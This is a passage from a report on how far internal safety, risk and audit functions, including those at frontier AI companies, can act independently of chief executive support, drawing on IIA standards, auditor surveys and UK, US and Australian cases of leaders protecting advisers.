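# Independence of internal safety and audit functions from chief executive support

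## What internal oversight functions do and how they depend on the chief executive

An internal oversight function is a person or team whose job is to check their own organisation's conduct or risks. Examples include safety teams, risk officers, compliance departments and internal auditors. Internal auditors specifically check whether risk management and controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates internal audit to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

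An internal safety or audit function normally has a charter, a head and a place on the organisation chart. It can have all of these and still be able to act only because the chief executive backs it. While that backing lasts, managers answer the team's questions, the finance department pays for its staff, and somebody fixes the faults it finds. If the backing ends, managers may stop replying even though the charter hasn't changed. The documents alone are therefore a poor guide to how the function would fare in a dispute with the chief executive.

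This dependence is awkward because the board needs such functions mainly to get information that doesn't come through the executives. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is legally responsible for risk oversight, while the executives (the agents) know more about the risks and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. If the executives also control the oversight function, its reports to the board have the same slant.

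### The Three Lines Model

The usual way to divide this work is the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line provides the organisation's products and services and manages the risks that come with them. The second line supports, monitors and challenges that risk management. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance, meaning an evidence-backed statement about whether the other two lines' arrangements work. The board sits above all three lines, and external auditors and regulators are outside the organisation. The lines are roles and need not match departments, so one team can hold both first-line and second-line roles.

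The three lines of defense model spread mostly through finance. According to Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, it originated around the turn of the century and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. He also applies the model to an AI company, where research leads and product managers would form the first line, under the executives responsible for research or technology. The second line would be the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the risk process. The third would be internal audit, led by the chief audit executive. The chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how reliable that report is.

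Safety researchers are harder to assign to a single line. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing first-line work, because the people who build a product are responsible for managing its risks. One who tests a colleague's model for dangerous capabilities and argues with the colleague about the results is closer to the second line. Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line duties but rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advises companies not to give them those duties. An outsider may well assume that the safety team provides internal oversight when nobody on the team has that job.

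When Schuett revised his later article in 2024, he found no public evidence of an internal audit function, the third line, at any frontier AI company, meaning the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had one, but it paid little attention to the risks AI poses to society. Gomez and colleagues describe a partial improvement, in that outside organisations now test particular models and safeguards, but there is little evidence that anyone provides assurance about governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

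Second-line work feeds into management's decisions, so the IIA regards the people who do it as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines". A company can give its chief risk officer or head of safety a direct line to the board, as some financial regulators require, but this gives only partial independence. Internal audit can be more independent if it answers to the board, has the access it needs and takes no part in the decisions it reviews. A chief audit executive who also runs compliance is no longer independent in that area, so the board needs a qualified outsider to check it.

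Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model object that second-line staff are too close to the people who earn the profits, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show. Schuett takes these objections seriously but does not abandon the model. It seems safest to treat it as a description of who should check whom, which leaves open whether those people are able to do so.

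### Independence, objectivity and authority

People often use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and a function can have any one of them without the other two.

Independence concerns a function's position. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define it as freedom from conditions that impair the function's ability to do its work without bias. Objectivity is an unbiased attitude that keeps individual auditors from subordinating their judgment to anyone else's. The IIA's *Standard 1110*, an earlier guide, gives everyday examples of how auditors lose objectivity, such as reviewing a department where they recently worked or having a bonus that depends on how satisfied the audited managers say they are.

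In this report, a function has authority if other people must act on its findings. The IIA uses the word in a weaker sense, to mean the free access to records, staff and the board that comes with a direct reporting line. Access matters, but an auditor with full access can still write reports that nobody acts on.

Three invented cases show the words coming apart:

- An auditor reports only to the board, and no manager can touch her pay or her post. She is reviewing a system she designed last year and is sure it is sound, and no one has to reply to her report. She has independence alone.
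- A safety researcher weighs the evidence on a new model with complete fairness. His manager runs the product, decides his promotion and can file the results away unread. He has objectivity alone.
- A risk officer must sign off every launch, so nothing ships without her. The chief executive can replace her tomorrow, and her bonus depends on launching on time. She has authority alone.

Outsiders can easily misjudge the risk officer's case. Her signature carries real power, so an observer who looked only at the launch procedure would rate the company highly.

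### Five questions about a function's powers

Interference with internal audit is common. *Ethics and Pressure* (Rittenberg, 2016) analysed a survey that 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries answered in early 2015. Of those who answered the question, 23% said that someone had directed them at least once in their careers to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to say. Among heads of audit the figure was 29%. These heads named the chief executive most often as a source of the pressure (38%), ahead of operations managers and the chief financial officer. The Journal of Accountancy reported a separate survey of 494 heads of audit in North America, in which more than half said they had been directed to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% to stay away from high-risk areas.

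These results are more than ten years old. The worldwide survey covered whole careers and reached people largely through professional mailing lists, so it cannot give a yearly rate, and it does not show how many auditors gave in to the pressure. Rittenberg adds that some of the pressure comes from honest disagreement about the facts. Even so, heads of internal audit most often name the chief executive, whose support the function most needs, as the source of pressure.

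The IIA lists the ways independence can be impaired: no direct contact with the board, attempts to narrow the agreed scope, restricted access to records or people, pressure to change findings, and a budget too small for the job. This list and the evidence on reprisals suggest five questions to ask of any oversight function, not only an audit team.

1. **Who appoints and pays the head?** A head who owes the job and next year's bonus to the chief executive has a reason to soften a finding before anyone asks.
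2. **Who can remove the head?** The threat of dismissal gives weight to every milder form of pressure, and it can work without anyone voicing it.
3. **Who controls money and access?** A chief executive who cannot dismiss the head may still be able to freeze hiring, or to let requests for data wait until the answers no longer matter.
4. **Who must act on a finding?** Someone may have a duty to fix the fault, to stop the work or at least to reply in writing. Without such a duty the function only gives advice.
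5. **Who protects the staff?** Rittenberg reports that auditors who resisted pressure sometimes suffered pay cuts, involuntary transfers or dismissal.

The fifth question matters even where the head is secure. In the same worldwide survey, 44% of the junior auditors who named a source of pressure said it came from the internal audit department itself. Rittenberg offers some innocent explanations, such as inexperienced staff raising immaterial points or drafting them badly. But a head who has given in to the chief executive may also pass the pressure down, and rules that protect only the head would then not protect the staff who found the problem.

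Good answers to some of the questions also do not make up for a bad answer to another. A head whom nobody can dismiss achieves little with two staff and no access to the systems. A large, well-funded team with full access may find every problem without getting any of them fixed.

### Which powers remain when support ends

One test joins the five questions: on the day the chief executive stops supporting the function, which powers remain?

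Suppose an AI company's head of safety reports to the chief executive, works from a budget that the chief executive can revise at any time, and may recommend delaying a model. If the chief executive withdraws support, the head can still write the recommendation, but keeps the staff, access to the model and the post only as long as the chief executive allows. If the board instead appoints the head, fixes the budget for the year and must answer every serious finding in writing within a month, the head can continue the work without the chief executive's support. Losing that support still hurts, because colleagues may become slow and unhelpful and the next year's budget is open to argument.

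An oversight function keeps a power without the chief executive's support only if the chief executive cannot cancel that power alone. Even a strongly worded charter therefore adds no protection if the chief executive can rewrite it. An annual budget protects a team until the next budget round, which may give it enough time to finish one investigation but not to see the repairs through.

Most of the powers that survive the test do so because the board holds them, and boards do not always support the function. In the worldwide survey, 12% of heads of audit named the board as a source of pressure and 6% named its audit committee. Some organisations have no separate body to act as the board. The IIA then allows the word "board" to cover the head of the organisation and senior management, so a reporting line to the board leads straight back to the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues, drawing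 on Schuett, list the difficulty of keeping genuine independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies among the obstacles to internal audit in frontier AI. Anyone applying the test should ask who chose the directors before giving much weight to a reporting line to them.

### What executive support still provides

The IIA (2025) holds that internal audit needs the support of both the board and senior management to succeed, and there are good practical reasons for this. An oversight function therefore should not keep the chief executive at a distance.

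Internal oversight functions most obviously depend on the chief executive for cooperation from staff. Schuett adopts six conditions for good information technology audits from earlier research, including support from senior management and quick, honest answers from the people under review. He expects both to be scarce at AI companies, some of which have a divide between product and safety teams and a history of disliking formal process. A rule can oblige an engineer to hand over a document, but the engineer's willingness to explain what is wrong with it depends a good deal on what they believe the boss wants.

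This affects information as well, because a right of access covers only what the auditor knows to ask for, and much useful information comes up in ordinary conversation. *The case for an independent reporting line*, from the Chartered IIA, the profession's British body, says the advantage of in-house auditors is their knowledge and relationships as insiders, but warns that insiders can become too closely aligned with the organisation. It compares audit without independence to a car with worn tyres, which drives well enough until it rains.

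A chief executive's support can also speed up repairs. A chief executive who accepts a finding can order the repair the same day, while a head of audit who has to go through the board may wait for its next meeting. The IIA regards quarterly private sessions between the board and the head of audit as leading practice, and one a year as the minimum. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If a finding just misses a quarterly session, most of that interval could pass before the directors hear of it, unless the head of audit can reach them between meetings.

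The chief executive's support also gives internal audit standing and money. The IIA recommends that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive on day-to-day matters, partly because this gives the auditor enough rank to challenge other senior managers. Decisions about the audit mandate stay with the board. The IIA's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* found that 59% of audit functions that described themselves as fully or almost fully aligned with the organisation's strategy had sufficient funding, against 29% of those only somewhat aligned. The IIA sees this as a reason to align, but funding could instead lead to alignment, since a well-funded team has more time to follow the strategy. The chief executive also has a large say in the strategy, so if a team's budget depends on alignment, the team has a reason to choose audits that the chief executive will like.

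## When officials cannot discipline the leader's advisers: public-sector cases

Leaders usually choose a few of their staff personally, such as a chief of staff, a strategist or a press adviser. These advisers speak with the leader's authority, which makes it difficult for an oversight function to respond when one of them breaks a rule. A protected adviser is one whom only the leader who appointed them can discipline or dismiss. Officials may be able to investigate a protected adviser and even publish their findings, but any punishment depends on the leader, who relies on the adviser's work and may have approved of the conduct.

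Companies seldom publish anything about such disputes, but governments leave codes, resignation letters and inquiry evidence that let outsiders follow what happened. The cases here concern political staff in the UK, the United States and Australia, as well as UK ministers, whose jobs depend on the Prime Minister in much the same way.

### UK special advisers and Dominic Cummings

Special advisers are temporary civil servants whom UK ministers appoint to give them political advice. There were 159 on 31 March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026*. As the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution* explains, the law exempts them from the impartiality it requires of other civil servants. It also forbids them to authorise public spending or manage civil servants other than special advisers.

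The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) leaves discipline to the minister who appointed the adviser. The Prime Minister can also end any appointment by withdrawing consent to it. No permanent official has either power. The Prime Minister had personally appointed 54 of the 159 advisers on the 2026 list, and so held both powers over them.

The Institute for Government's *Special advisers’ code of conduct* points out that the code does not name anyone to investigate a possible breach. A civil servant who objects to an adviser's behaviour can complain inside the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, the independent body that oversees civil service recruitment. The commission can recommend a remedy to the department, but it cannot discipline the adviser. Ministers are often too busy to supervise their advisers, and many advisers say they have never had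 an appraisal.

In August 2019 Dominic Cummings, the senior adviser to Boris Johnson, dismissed Sonia Khan, who worked for the chancellor, Sajid Javid, reportedly because she had been in contact with her previous boss, Philip Hammond. *Special advisers and the Johnson government*, by Durrant, Blacklaws and Zodgekar, says that Cummings did not consult Javid first and that a police officer escorted Khan out of Downing Street. Under the rules, Javid was responsible for disciplining Khan and only the Prime Minister could overrule him, so Cummings had neither power. Durrant and colleagues thought that Khan's legal claim might show whether Johnson had approved the dismissal beforehand, but the government settled with her in November 2020 and no tribunal heard the evidence.

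A month after the dismissal, the Cabinet Office issued a new model contract for special advisers that made the Prime Minister's chief of staff responsible for discipline and grievances. Nobody in Downing Street formally held that title. However, people often described Cummings and Lee Cain, the director of communications, as de facto chiefs of staff, so Cummings might have had to handle grievances against himself.

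In February 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked his Chancellor, Sajid Javid, to dismiss all his advisers and accept a team that would work jointly for the Treasury and Downing Street. Javid resigned instead. Durrant and colleagues described an atmosphere of fear among advisers and expected them to become reluctant to raise inconvenient truths. Earlier prime ministers had also forced out other ministers' advisers, as David Cameron did in 2014 after an inquiry found that an adviser to Theresa May had briefed against a colleague. Under Johnson this happened more often, and his own advisers seemed to be the ones forcing people out.

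Cummings came under scrutiny in May 2020, when newspapers reported that he had travelled from London to Durham during the coronavirus lockdown. Johnson was both the Prime Minister and the minister who had appointed him, so officials had nobody else to take the matter to. Johnson defended him in public. Cummings also held a televised press conference in the Downing Street garden, which was highly unusual because ministers normally answer for their advisers. He said there that he often made decisions without telling the Prime Minister. A few days later, Durham Police concluded that his drive to the town of Barnard Castle might have been a minor breach of the rules, and took no action.

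The officials who worked alongside Cummings gave their fullest account more than three years later, to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had legal powers to compel evidence. One of them, Helen MacNamara, had been responsible for checking conduct as head of the Cabinet Office's propriety and ethics team before she became deputy cabinet secretary. Messages from August 2020 show Cummings pressing Johnson to move her out of the Cabinet Office and complaining that she was trying to get special advisers fired. MacNamara told the inquiry she was disappointed that Johnson had not rebuked Cummings for his violent and misogynistic language. Simon Case, a senior official who later became cabinet secretary, had warned Johnson in July 2020 that good candidates were refusing to work in Downing Street because of its toxic reputation.

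The inquiry published its report on political decision-making, known as Module 2, in November 2025. It described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government and called Cummings a destabilising influence who contributed to fear and distrust. It also criticised Johnson for failing to deal with that culture and at times encouraging it. The findings came five years after Cummings left, and the inquiry had no power to punish anyone.

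Cummings left in November 2020, after he lost Johnson's confidence in a quarrel over whether Cain should become chief of staff. Earlier complaints about his conduct had not led to his removal in sixteen months. He could hardly have stayed once Johnson wanted him gone, and an adviser who had behaved perfectly would have been just as vulnerable to dismissal.

Little has changed for special advisers since. In January 2022 Johnson announced a review of their code and its enforcement, but the Institute for Government found that no further details had followed. Since December 2023 new advisers have had a probation period, during which they can lose their jobs for unsatisfactory conduct. But there is still no independent investigator for an established adviser whom the Prime Minister wants to keep.

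### The UK adviser on ministerial standards

In 2006 the UK Prime Minister, Tony Blair, created the post of independent adviser to the Prime Minister on the Ministerial Code, which sets the standards of conduct for ministers. Until 2024 the adviser could not open an inquiry without the Prime Minister's agreement.

Sir Alex Allan held the post when civil servants accused the home secretary, Priti Patel, of bullying. He concluded in November 2020 that she had broken the code, even if unintentionally. Johnson disagreed and kept her in office, and Allan resigned. The FDA, a trade union for senior civil servants, challenged Johnson's decision in the High Court and lost. The case illustrates the gap between investigating and punishing. Allan had completed his inquiry and reached a clear view, and the government had published his findings, but Johnson was not obliged to accept that there had been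 a breach.

Johnson appointed Lord Geidt as Allan's successor in April 2021. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial code* says Geidt's terms still let the Prime Minister decide whether an investigation should take place. A revised code in May 2022 added that the Prime Minister would normally consent. Lord Evans chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics. The Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog expresses concern at failure of Prime Minister* reported that he welcomed a new expectation that reasons for blocking an inquiry would normally be public, but regretted that the government had not adopted the rest of his committee's package.

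Geidt resigned the following month. The Institute for Government's *Independent adviser on ministerial standards* traces his departure to months of strain over "partygate", the scandal about gatherings in government buildings during lockdown, and finally to a dispute with Johnson about international law and trade policy. Resignation was the strongest protest open to either man, but the two resignations left ministers without an independent adviser for a total of around eleven months. The next adviser, Sir Laurie Magnus, took office on 22 December 2022.

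In November 2024, Sir Keir Starmer's government allowed the ethics adviser to start inquiries without the Prime Minister's consent. The Jersey Evening Post's *Ethics adviser able to launch inquiries into wrongdoing without PM’s consent* reported that the old text had allowed the Prime Minister to stop an inquiry on public interest grounds. Under the current *Terms of reference for the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards*, dated October 2025, the adviser only has to notify the Prime Minister in writing before starting. Ministers must supply the information the adviser reasonably needs. The adviser can recommend a penalty and can require the government to publish the advice. The Prime Minister still decides whether the minister stays, as "the ultimate judge of the standards of behaviour expected of a minister".

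Two cases suggest that published advice can have quick effects. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) describes in his annual report how Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, referred herself to him on 3 September 2025 over her property and tax affairs. On 5 September he advised that she had breached the code, and she resigned that day.

Josh Simons, a junior minister, resigned in February 2026 after Magnus, an adviser with no power to dismiss anyone, had cleared him over allegations that a think tank he used to run had paid a firm to look into journalists. Henrys, in *Cabinet Office minister Josh Simons resigns over Labour Together ‘distraction’*, quotes Magnus's letter, which found no basis for a breach but invited Starmer to consider whether Simons still had his confidence. Simons resigned the next day without waiting for Starmer's answer.

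The gap remains because the terms provide no further step if a Prime Minister rejects a finding. The adviser cannot appeal to Parliament or a court, and could do little except publish, protest or resign. Starmer did not dispute either piece of advice, so neither case repeated the disagreement that led Allan to resign.

Inquiries into the Prime Minister are harder still. In spring 2026 Magnus received letters asking him to investigate Starmer's statements about the appointment of Lord Mandelson as ambassador to the United States. He replied that the evidence disclosed in Parliament gave no basis for an investigation. Nation.Cymru's *PM’s ethics tsar rules out investigation into Starmer’s disappearing WhatsApps* reported that in June he also declined to look into Starmer's use of disappearing messages, because an inquiry needed "some element of factual evidence and not supposition alone". Both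 refusals may have been correct, but requiring evidence before an inquiry is awkward when the complaint is about the missing evidence. Any report on a Prime Minister would also go to the Prime Minister for a decision.

The adviser's powers also have no basis in law. Transparency International UK notes that each Prime Minister issues a new Ministerial Code by convention, and the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code* (2010) went through nine versions between September 2010 and October 2025. The terms of reference oblige the Prime Minister to consult the adviser before changing the code, but not to follow the advice. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, inherited the 2025 arrangements and could restore the veto by publishing a new version of the code. Because he could do this alone, those arrangements do not really give the power away under the test from the previous section.

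Special advisers remain outside these arrangements because Magnus's remit covers only the personal conduct of ministers. When he discussed leaks before the November 2025 Budget, he mentioned special advisers in passing, as people for whom ministers are responsible. An adviser like Cummings would fall outside his remit, as Cummings himself fell outside Allan's.

### Kellyanne Conway and the Hatch Act

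American officials were better placed in 2019, because the rule was an Act of Congress and an independent agency could investigate without asking the White House. The Hatch Act of 1939 bars most federal employees from using their official position to influence elections. The Office of Special Counsel enforces the Act. It is separate from the Justice Department's special counsels, who run criminal investigations.

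In March 2018 the Office of Special Counsel reported that Kellyanne Conway, counselor to President Donald Trump, had broken the Hatch Act in two television interviews about a Senate election in Alabama. Trump took no action, and Conway went on criticising Democratic candidates while speaking in her official role. When a reporter raised the Act in May 2019, she replied, "Let me know when the jail sentence starts." In June the agency sent Trump a second report, which found repeated violations and recommended that he remove her from federal service. Trump had appointed the agency's head, Henry Kerner, so it was difficult to dismiss the report as the work of political opponents.

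The next day, Trump said in a television interview that he would not fire Conway and that the agency seemed to be trying to take away her right to free speech. The White House counsel also disputed the agency's reasoning and procedure. A House committee subpoenaed her to testify, but the White House directed her not to appear. Conway stayed until August 2020, when she left for family reasons.

The agency would have taken an ordinary federal employee's case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal that can fine, suspend or dismiss staff. It did not do this with senior White House staff because it believed only the president could discipline them. The tribunal also had no members in 2019, so even the ordinary route was partly blocked.

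In May 2024, the agency changed its policy so that it would bring White House cases before the tribunal like any others. In April 2025, under new leadership in Trump's second term, it withdrew that policy and went back to referring White House staff to the president, although the Act had not changed. The reform depended on who ran the agency, and the president can replace that person. The inspectors general who audit federal departments have the same weakness.

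### Ministerial staff in Australia

Australian ministers employ their political staff under the Members of Parliament (Staff) Act 1984. For most of the Act's life, the government of the day enforced conduct rules itself. Official standards for ministerial staff existed from 2008, but the Prime Minister's office was responsible for applying them.

The weakness of this arrangement became plain in 2021, after Brittany Higgins, a former ministerial staff member, said publicly that a colleague had raped her in a minister's office at Parliament House. There were also claims that people in Prime Minister Scott Morrison's office had briefed journalists against her partner. Morrison asked his chief of staff, John Kunkel, who ran that office, to investigate. Kunkel reported in May that he was not in a position to find that the briefing had taken place. This may have been a fair reading of the evidence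 he had, but a sceptical outsider had no good reason to rely on it, and a staff member who knew something would have had to tell Morrison's closest aide.

Kate Jenkins, the Sex Discrimination Commissioner, reviewed the whole parliamentary workplace and reported in November 2021. About half the people who answered her survey had experienced bullying, sexual harassment or actual or attempted sexual assault there. She recommended codes of conduct and an independent body to enforce them. Parliament created the Independent Parliamentary Standards Commission by statute, and it opened in October 2024.

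The commission can investigate complaints about the behaviour of parliamentarians and their staff. If it makes a serious finding against a parliamentarian, it can refer the case to a parliamentary committee, and the relevant chamber can then impose a penalty such as a suspension. For staff, it makes recommendations to their employer, who in a minister's office is the minister. Australia has therefore moved investigations outside the leader's circle, but employers still decide most penalties for staff.

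It has also accepted less publicity than the UK. The commission does most of its work in confidence, which protects people who complain about harassment and probably makes them more willing to come forward. But a minister who ignores a confidential recommendation suffers less political damage than one who ignores a published one. The commission also deals only with behaviour at work, so an adviser who misled officials or took decisions without authority could fall outside its remit. Allegations of corruption go to a separate national body.

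### Investigating, publishing and punishing

| Case | Who could investigate | Who could publish | Who could punish | What happened | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK special advisers (Cummings, 2019–2020) | The code named nobody | The Prime Minister; later a public inquiry | The Prime Minister | Johnson kept him until their relationship failed | Probation for new advisers, but no independent investigator |
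| UK ministers (Patel, 2020) | The independent adviser, if the Prime Minister agreed | The Prime Minister | The Prime Minister | Johnson rejected the finding and the adviser resigned | The adviser can open inquiries and require publication |
| US White House staff (Conway, 2019) | The Office of Special Counsel | The Office of Special Counsel | The president | Trump declined to remove her | A 2024 policy of using the tribunal, withdrawn in 2025 |
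| Australian ministerial staff (2021) | The Prime Minister's chief of staff | The Prime Minister | The employing minister or the Prime Minister | The chief of staff made no finding | An independent commission investigates; the employer still decides |

Reformers in the UK and Australia made the most progress on who may investigate, some on publication, and very little on punishment. The American agency tried to move punishment to a tribunal in 2024, but the change lasted less than a year. Leaders seem much more willing to let others investigate their advisers than punish them.

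Independent investigation is still worth having. Without it, Johnson never had to respond to a formal finding about Cummings and could simply say he was satisfied. Allan's inquiry at least forced him to disagree in public with a named expert. Publication makes doing nothing more politically damaging, though how much depends on the leader. Starmer's ministers resigned within a day or so of the adviser's letter. Trump suffered little political damage from ignoring an equally public report, and he may even have gained from it among supporters who saw the agency as hostile.

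The leaders did not have to give detailed reasons, either. A UK minister who overrules a department's most senior official on spending must issue a written direction, but a Prime Minister who rejects a finding about a colleague's conduct has no similar duty. Johnson and Trump both explained themselves briefly and in terms they chose. A duty to answer each finding in writing would have made a weak answer easier to see, though the leaders would still have held the power.

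### Does an elected leader's accountability justify sole control?

Governments defend these arrangements on democratic and constitutional grounds. The UK policy statement on the May 2022 changes, *Revisions to the Ministerial Code and the role of the Independent Adviser*, says the Prime Minister is responsible for the code because he or she is "the democratically accountable leader" of the government. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *The government should go beyond a low level of ambition* (2022) explains that successive administrations had resisted making the adviser more independent because this would override the Prime Minister's prerogative, the inherited power to organise the government as he or she sees fit.

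There are good reasons not to let officials discipline a leader's advisers. Nobody votes for an adviser or an ethics official. If officials could dismiss the people around an elected leader, they could shape a government that voters had chosen, and the leader would have to answer for a team picked partly by others. Political opponents would also have a strong incentive to file complaints. Magnus has received a growing number of requests from MPs and the public to open inquiries, which he attributes partly to his new freedom to start them.

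The defence assumes that leaders answer for their advisers, but they have a poor record of doing so. Durrant and colleagues recall that Adam Smith advised the culture secretary, Jeremy Hunt, while Hunt was deciding on a takeover bid by News International. Smith's contacts with the company proved inappropriate. He lost his job in 2012, while Hunt answered questions in Parliament and stayed in office. Cummings faced journalists himself and also kept his job. Parliament could not easily question him, because ministers decide whether their advisers may give evidence to its committees. Leaders also cannot properly account for decisions that their advisers took without telling them.

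Elections are a slow and blunt way to discipline one member of staff. Trump openly refused to discipline Conway, and American voters could in principle have held that against him, but they had to wait seventeen months and then weigh it against everything else he had done. An election is also a particularly bad remedy for a Hatch Act violation, because the Act exists to stop officials using public office to influence elections.

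Leaders do sometimes face consequences, however. Johnson had to announce his resignation in July 2022, after dozens of ministers had quit over his handling of allegations against Chris Pincher, whom he had made deputy chief whip, and he left office that September. His colleagues in effect punished him for protecting someone, which is the kind of accountability the defence predicts, and they did so without an election. But this happened because his party had gradually lost patience with him, and officials who had complained about Cummings two years earlier could not have planned on that.

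Even if accepted in full, the constitutional objection applies only to the decision to punish, and the committee answered it on that basis. It proposed that the adviser should decide whether to investigate and whether a minister had broken the code, and that the Prime Minister alone should decide the penalty. A leader could then say that a breach did not deserve dismissal, but could not deny the breach. The UK has adopted only part of this proposal. The adviser can now start an inquiry, but still only advises the Prime Minister on whether a breach occurred, so a Prime Minister could still reject the adviser's finding, as Johnson rejected Allan's.

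The committee's division seems right for ministers, who hold office because the Prime Minister leads a majority in Parliament. Advisers seem to have a weaker claim to even that much protection. They are publicly paid employees, most voters have never heard of them, and a leader can replace one without upsetting the balance of a cabinet. If a tribunal dismissed an adviser for a proven breach, the leader could still choose the replacement.

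### What carries over to companies

A company's chief executive has no electoral mandate. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her without waiting for a fixed date. A board committee that disciplines the chief executive's chief of staff is using authority the board already has, so the democratic defence has almost no force in a company. Directors who say that the chief executive's team is outside their remit are giving up a power that UK officials never had.

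That power depends on the directors' ability to use it. A founder who controls most of the voting shares can usually replace the board, and directors who expect this may treat the founder much as Whitehall treated Johnson. The board's right to act on a finding about a close colleague of the chief executive is also of little use if the chief executive receives the finding first and decides whether to pass it on.

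Companies also lack the publicity that gave the UK adviser most of his influence. A finding about a senior aide normally stays inside the company, and no parliament or public inquiry will reveal it five years later. The head of an oversight function therefore needs another audience outside the chief executive's control, and the obvious one is non-executive directors who receive the finding at the same time as the chief executive.

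The public cases also show two drafting mistakes that a company can easily avoid. The UK code named no investigator, and in practice the question fell to whoever was closest to the leader. Kunkel's inquiry and the 2019 adviser contract gave the leader's own office the job of handling complaints about itself. A company can specify in advance who investigates the chief executive's staff and require that this person not work for the chief executive or anyone under investigation.

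The board should leave the hiring of a chief of staff to the chief executive, but it can keep the final decision on proven misconduct for itself. Durrant and colleagues warned that ministers might not trust advisers whom Downing Street had imposed on them, and might then stop asking them for advice on difficult issues. A chief executive could well react the same way to a chief of staff picked by the directors. Suppose a chief of staff tells engineers to withhold test results from the safety team. The head of safety reports this to the chief executive and to two non-executive directors on the same day, someone outside the chief executive's office establishes the facts, and the directors decide what happens to the chief of staff. If they dismiss him, the chief executive chooses his replacement.

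## Appointing, paying and reporting: the line to the board

The head of safety in that example took a finding about the chief of staff to two directors without asking the chief executive. Few people would do this if the chief executive set their pay and could easily replace them. Internal auditors address this problem through dual reporting. The chief audit executive reports functionally to the board, which approves the audit team's mandate, plan and budget and the appointment of its head. The rules differ on whether the board also decides the head's pay. The chief audit executive reports administratively to a manager, usually the chief executive, on day-to-day matters such as leave and expenses. The IIA's earlier standards already suggested a "dual-reporting relationship", as *Standards Update Mapping new to old* records, and its *Global Internal Audit Standards* of 2024 set out in detail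 what each side should do.

### Building the two lines

The chief audit executive drafts the internal audit charter and discusses it with the board and senior management, and the board approves it. The charter states what kinds of work the team does, where it sits in the organisation and whom it reports to. The IIA also wants the charter to describe the administrative reporting line, including who approves the chief audit executive's expenses and who reviews their performance. Precise wording is useful because an administrative power can turn into control over the work. For example, a manager who approves travel can keep auditors away from a site by refusing to pay the fares.

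"The board" usually means its audit committee. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) says that discussions about the internal audit team's mandate and position do not normally involve the full board. The strength of the reporting line therefore depends on a few directors, and an outsider should find out who they are.

The board must also authorise the appointment of the chief audit executive, with senior management giving its views. But if the chief executive runs the search and presents a single candidate, the directors can approve the appointment without having had any real influence over it. The IIA suggests that directors read candidates' CVs and take part in interviews before the selection. It also says the board should appoint an interim head when the post is empty, which stops a chief executive from leaving it vacant and directing the team through a deputy.

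The board also approves the audit plan and the budget, and the chief audit executive must report significant changes to them during the year. Directors can easily overlook this duty. They may approve a good plan in January and never learn that its most important audit had shrunk by October.

Pay and appraisal are the weakest part of the IIA's arrangement. The 2024 standards call only for the board to "provide input to senior management" on the chief audit executive's performance and pay, so management can still make both decisions. A head of audit whom only the board can appoint may therefore depend on the chief executive for a bonus. The IIA has a practical reason to involve management, since the human resources department normally handles pay and directors see little of an auditor's daily work. But the board could just as well ask managers for their views and then decide itself, and an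 oversight function that has to survive a quarrel with the chief executive should be designed this way.

The chief audit executive also needs private meetings with the board. It is best to schedule these in advance, so that nobody has to ask for one and risk the chief executive treating the request as an accusation. The IIA expects the chief audit executive to tell senior management that the meetings take place, unless that would be inappropriate, for instance because the subject is misconduct by a senior manager. The board and the chief audit executive should also agree beforehand which problems must go to the board and how. If the chief audit executive and management have a disagreement about an audit's scope or findings that could affect the audit team's work, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to intervene.

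At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent. The confirmation must include any incidents that may have impaired independence and what was done about them. If the chief executive withheld records during the year, the confirmation should therefore include that, even if the records were eventually provided.

The head of audit writes this annual confirmation, so one who gave in to pressure would have to admit it to the people who can remove them. The IIA partly addresses this problem by asking the board to make its own inquiries of management and the head of audit about limits on scope, access, authority or resources. Directors will learn more if they ask specific questions, such as which audits the team dropped, which requests for data went unanswered for a month, and which findings changed between the first draft and the final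 report. They could also ask one or two of the audit staff the same questions.

The chief executive can safely keep control of leave, routine expenses and office arrangements, and a say in appointments. The IIA prefers the head of audit to report administratively to the chief executive rather than to another executive, because auditors often have to review that executive's department. A head of audit who reports to the chief financial officer will at some point have to audit the treasury, which the same officer runs.

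An organisation can depart from much of this and still conform to the standards. The IIA calls the duties of the board and senior management "essential conditions". If the chief audit executive agrees with the board and management that a condition is unnecessary, the audit head records the reasons and whatever will replace it. An audit head who disagrees may conclude that the function can't conform, and must then document why and share that record with the outside assessor who reviews the function's quality. This flexibility is reasonable for a small charity. In a company with a forceful chief executive, though, waiving a condition could weaken the audit head, who is also the person who has to refuse the waiver. The guide also recommends that an audit head who discusses the conditions with the board and senior management separately should meet senior management first. This is courteous and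 usually sensible, but it gives a hostile chief executive time to speak to the directors before the audit head does.

### Stricter rules for banks

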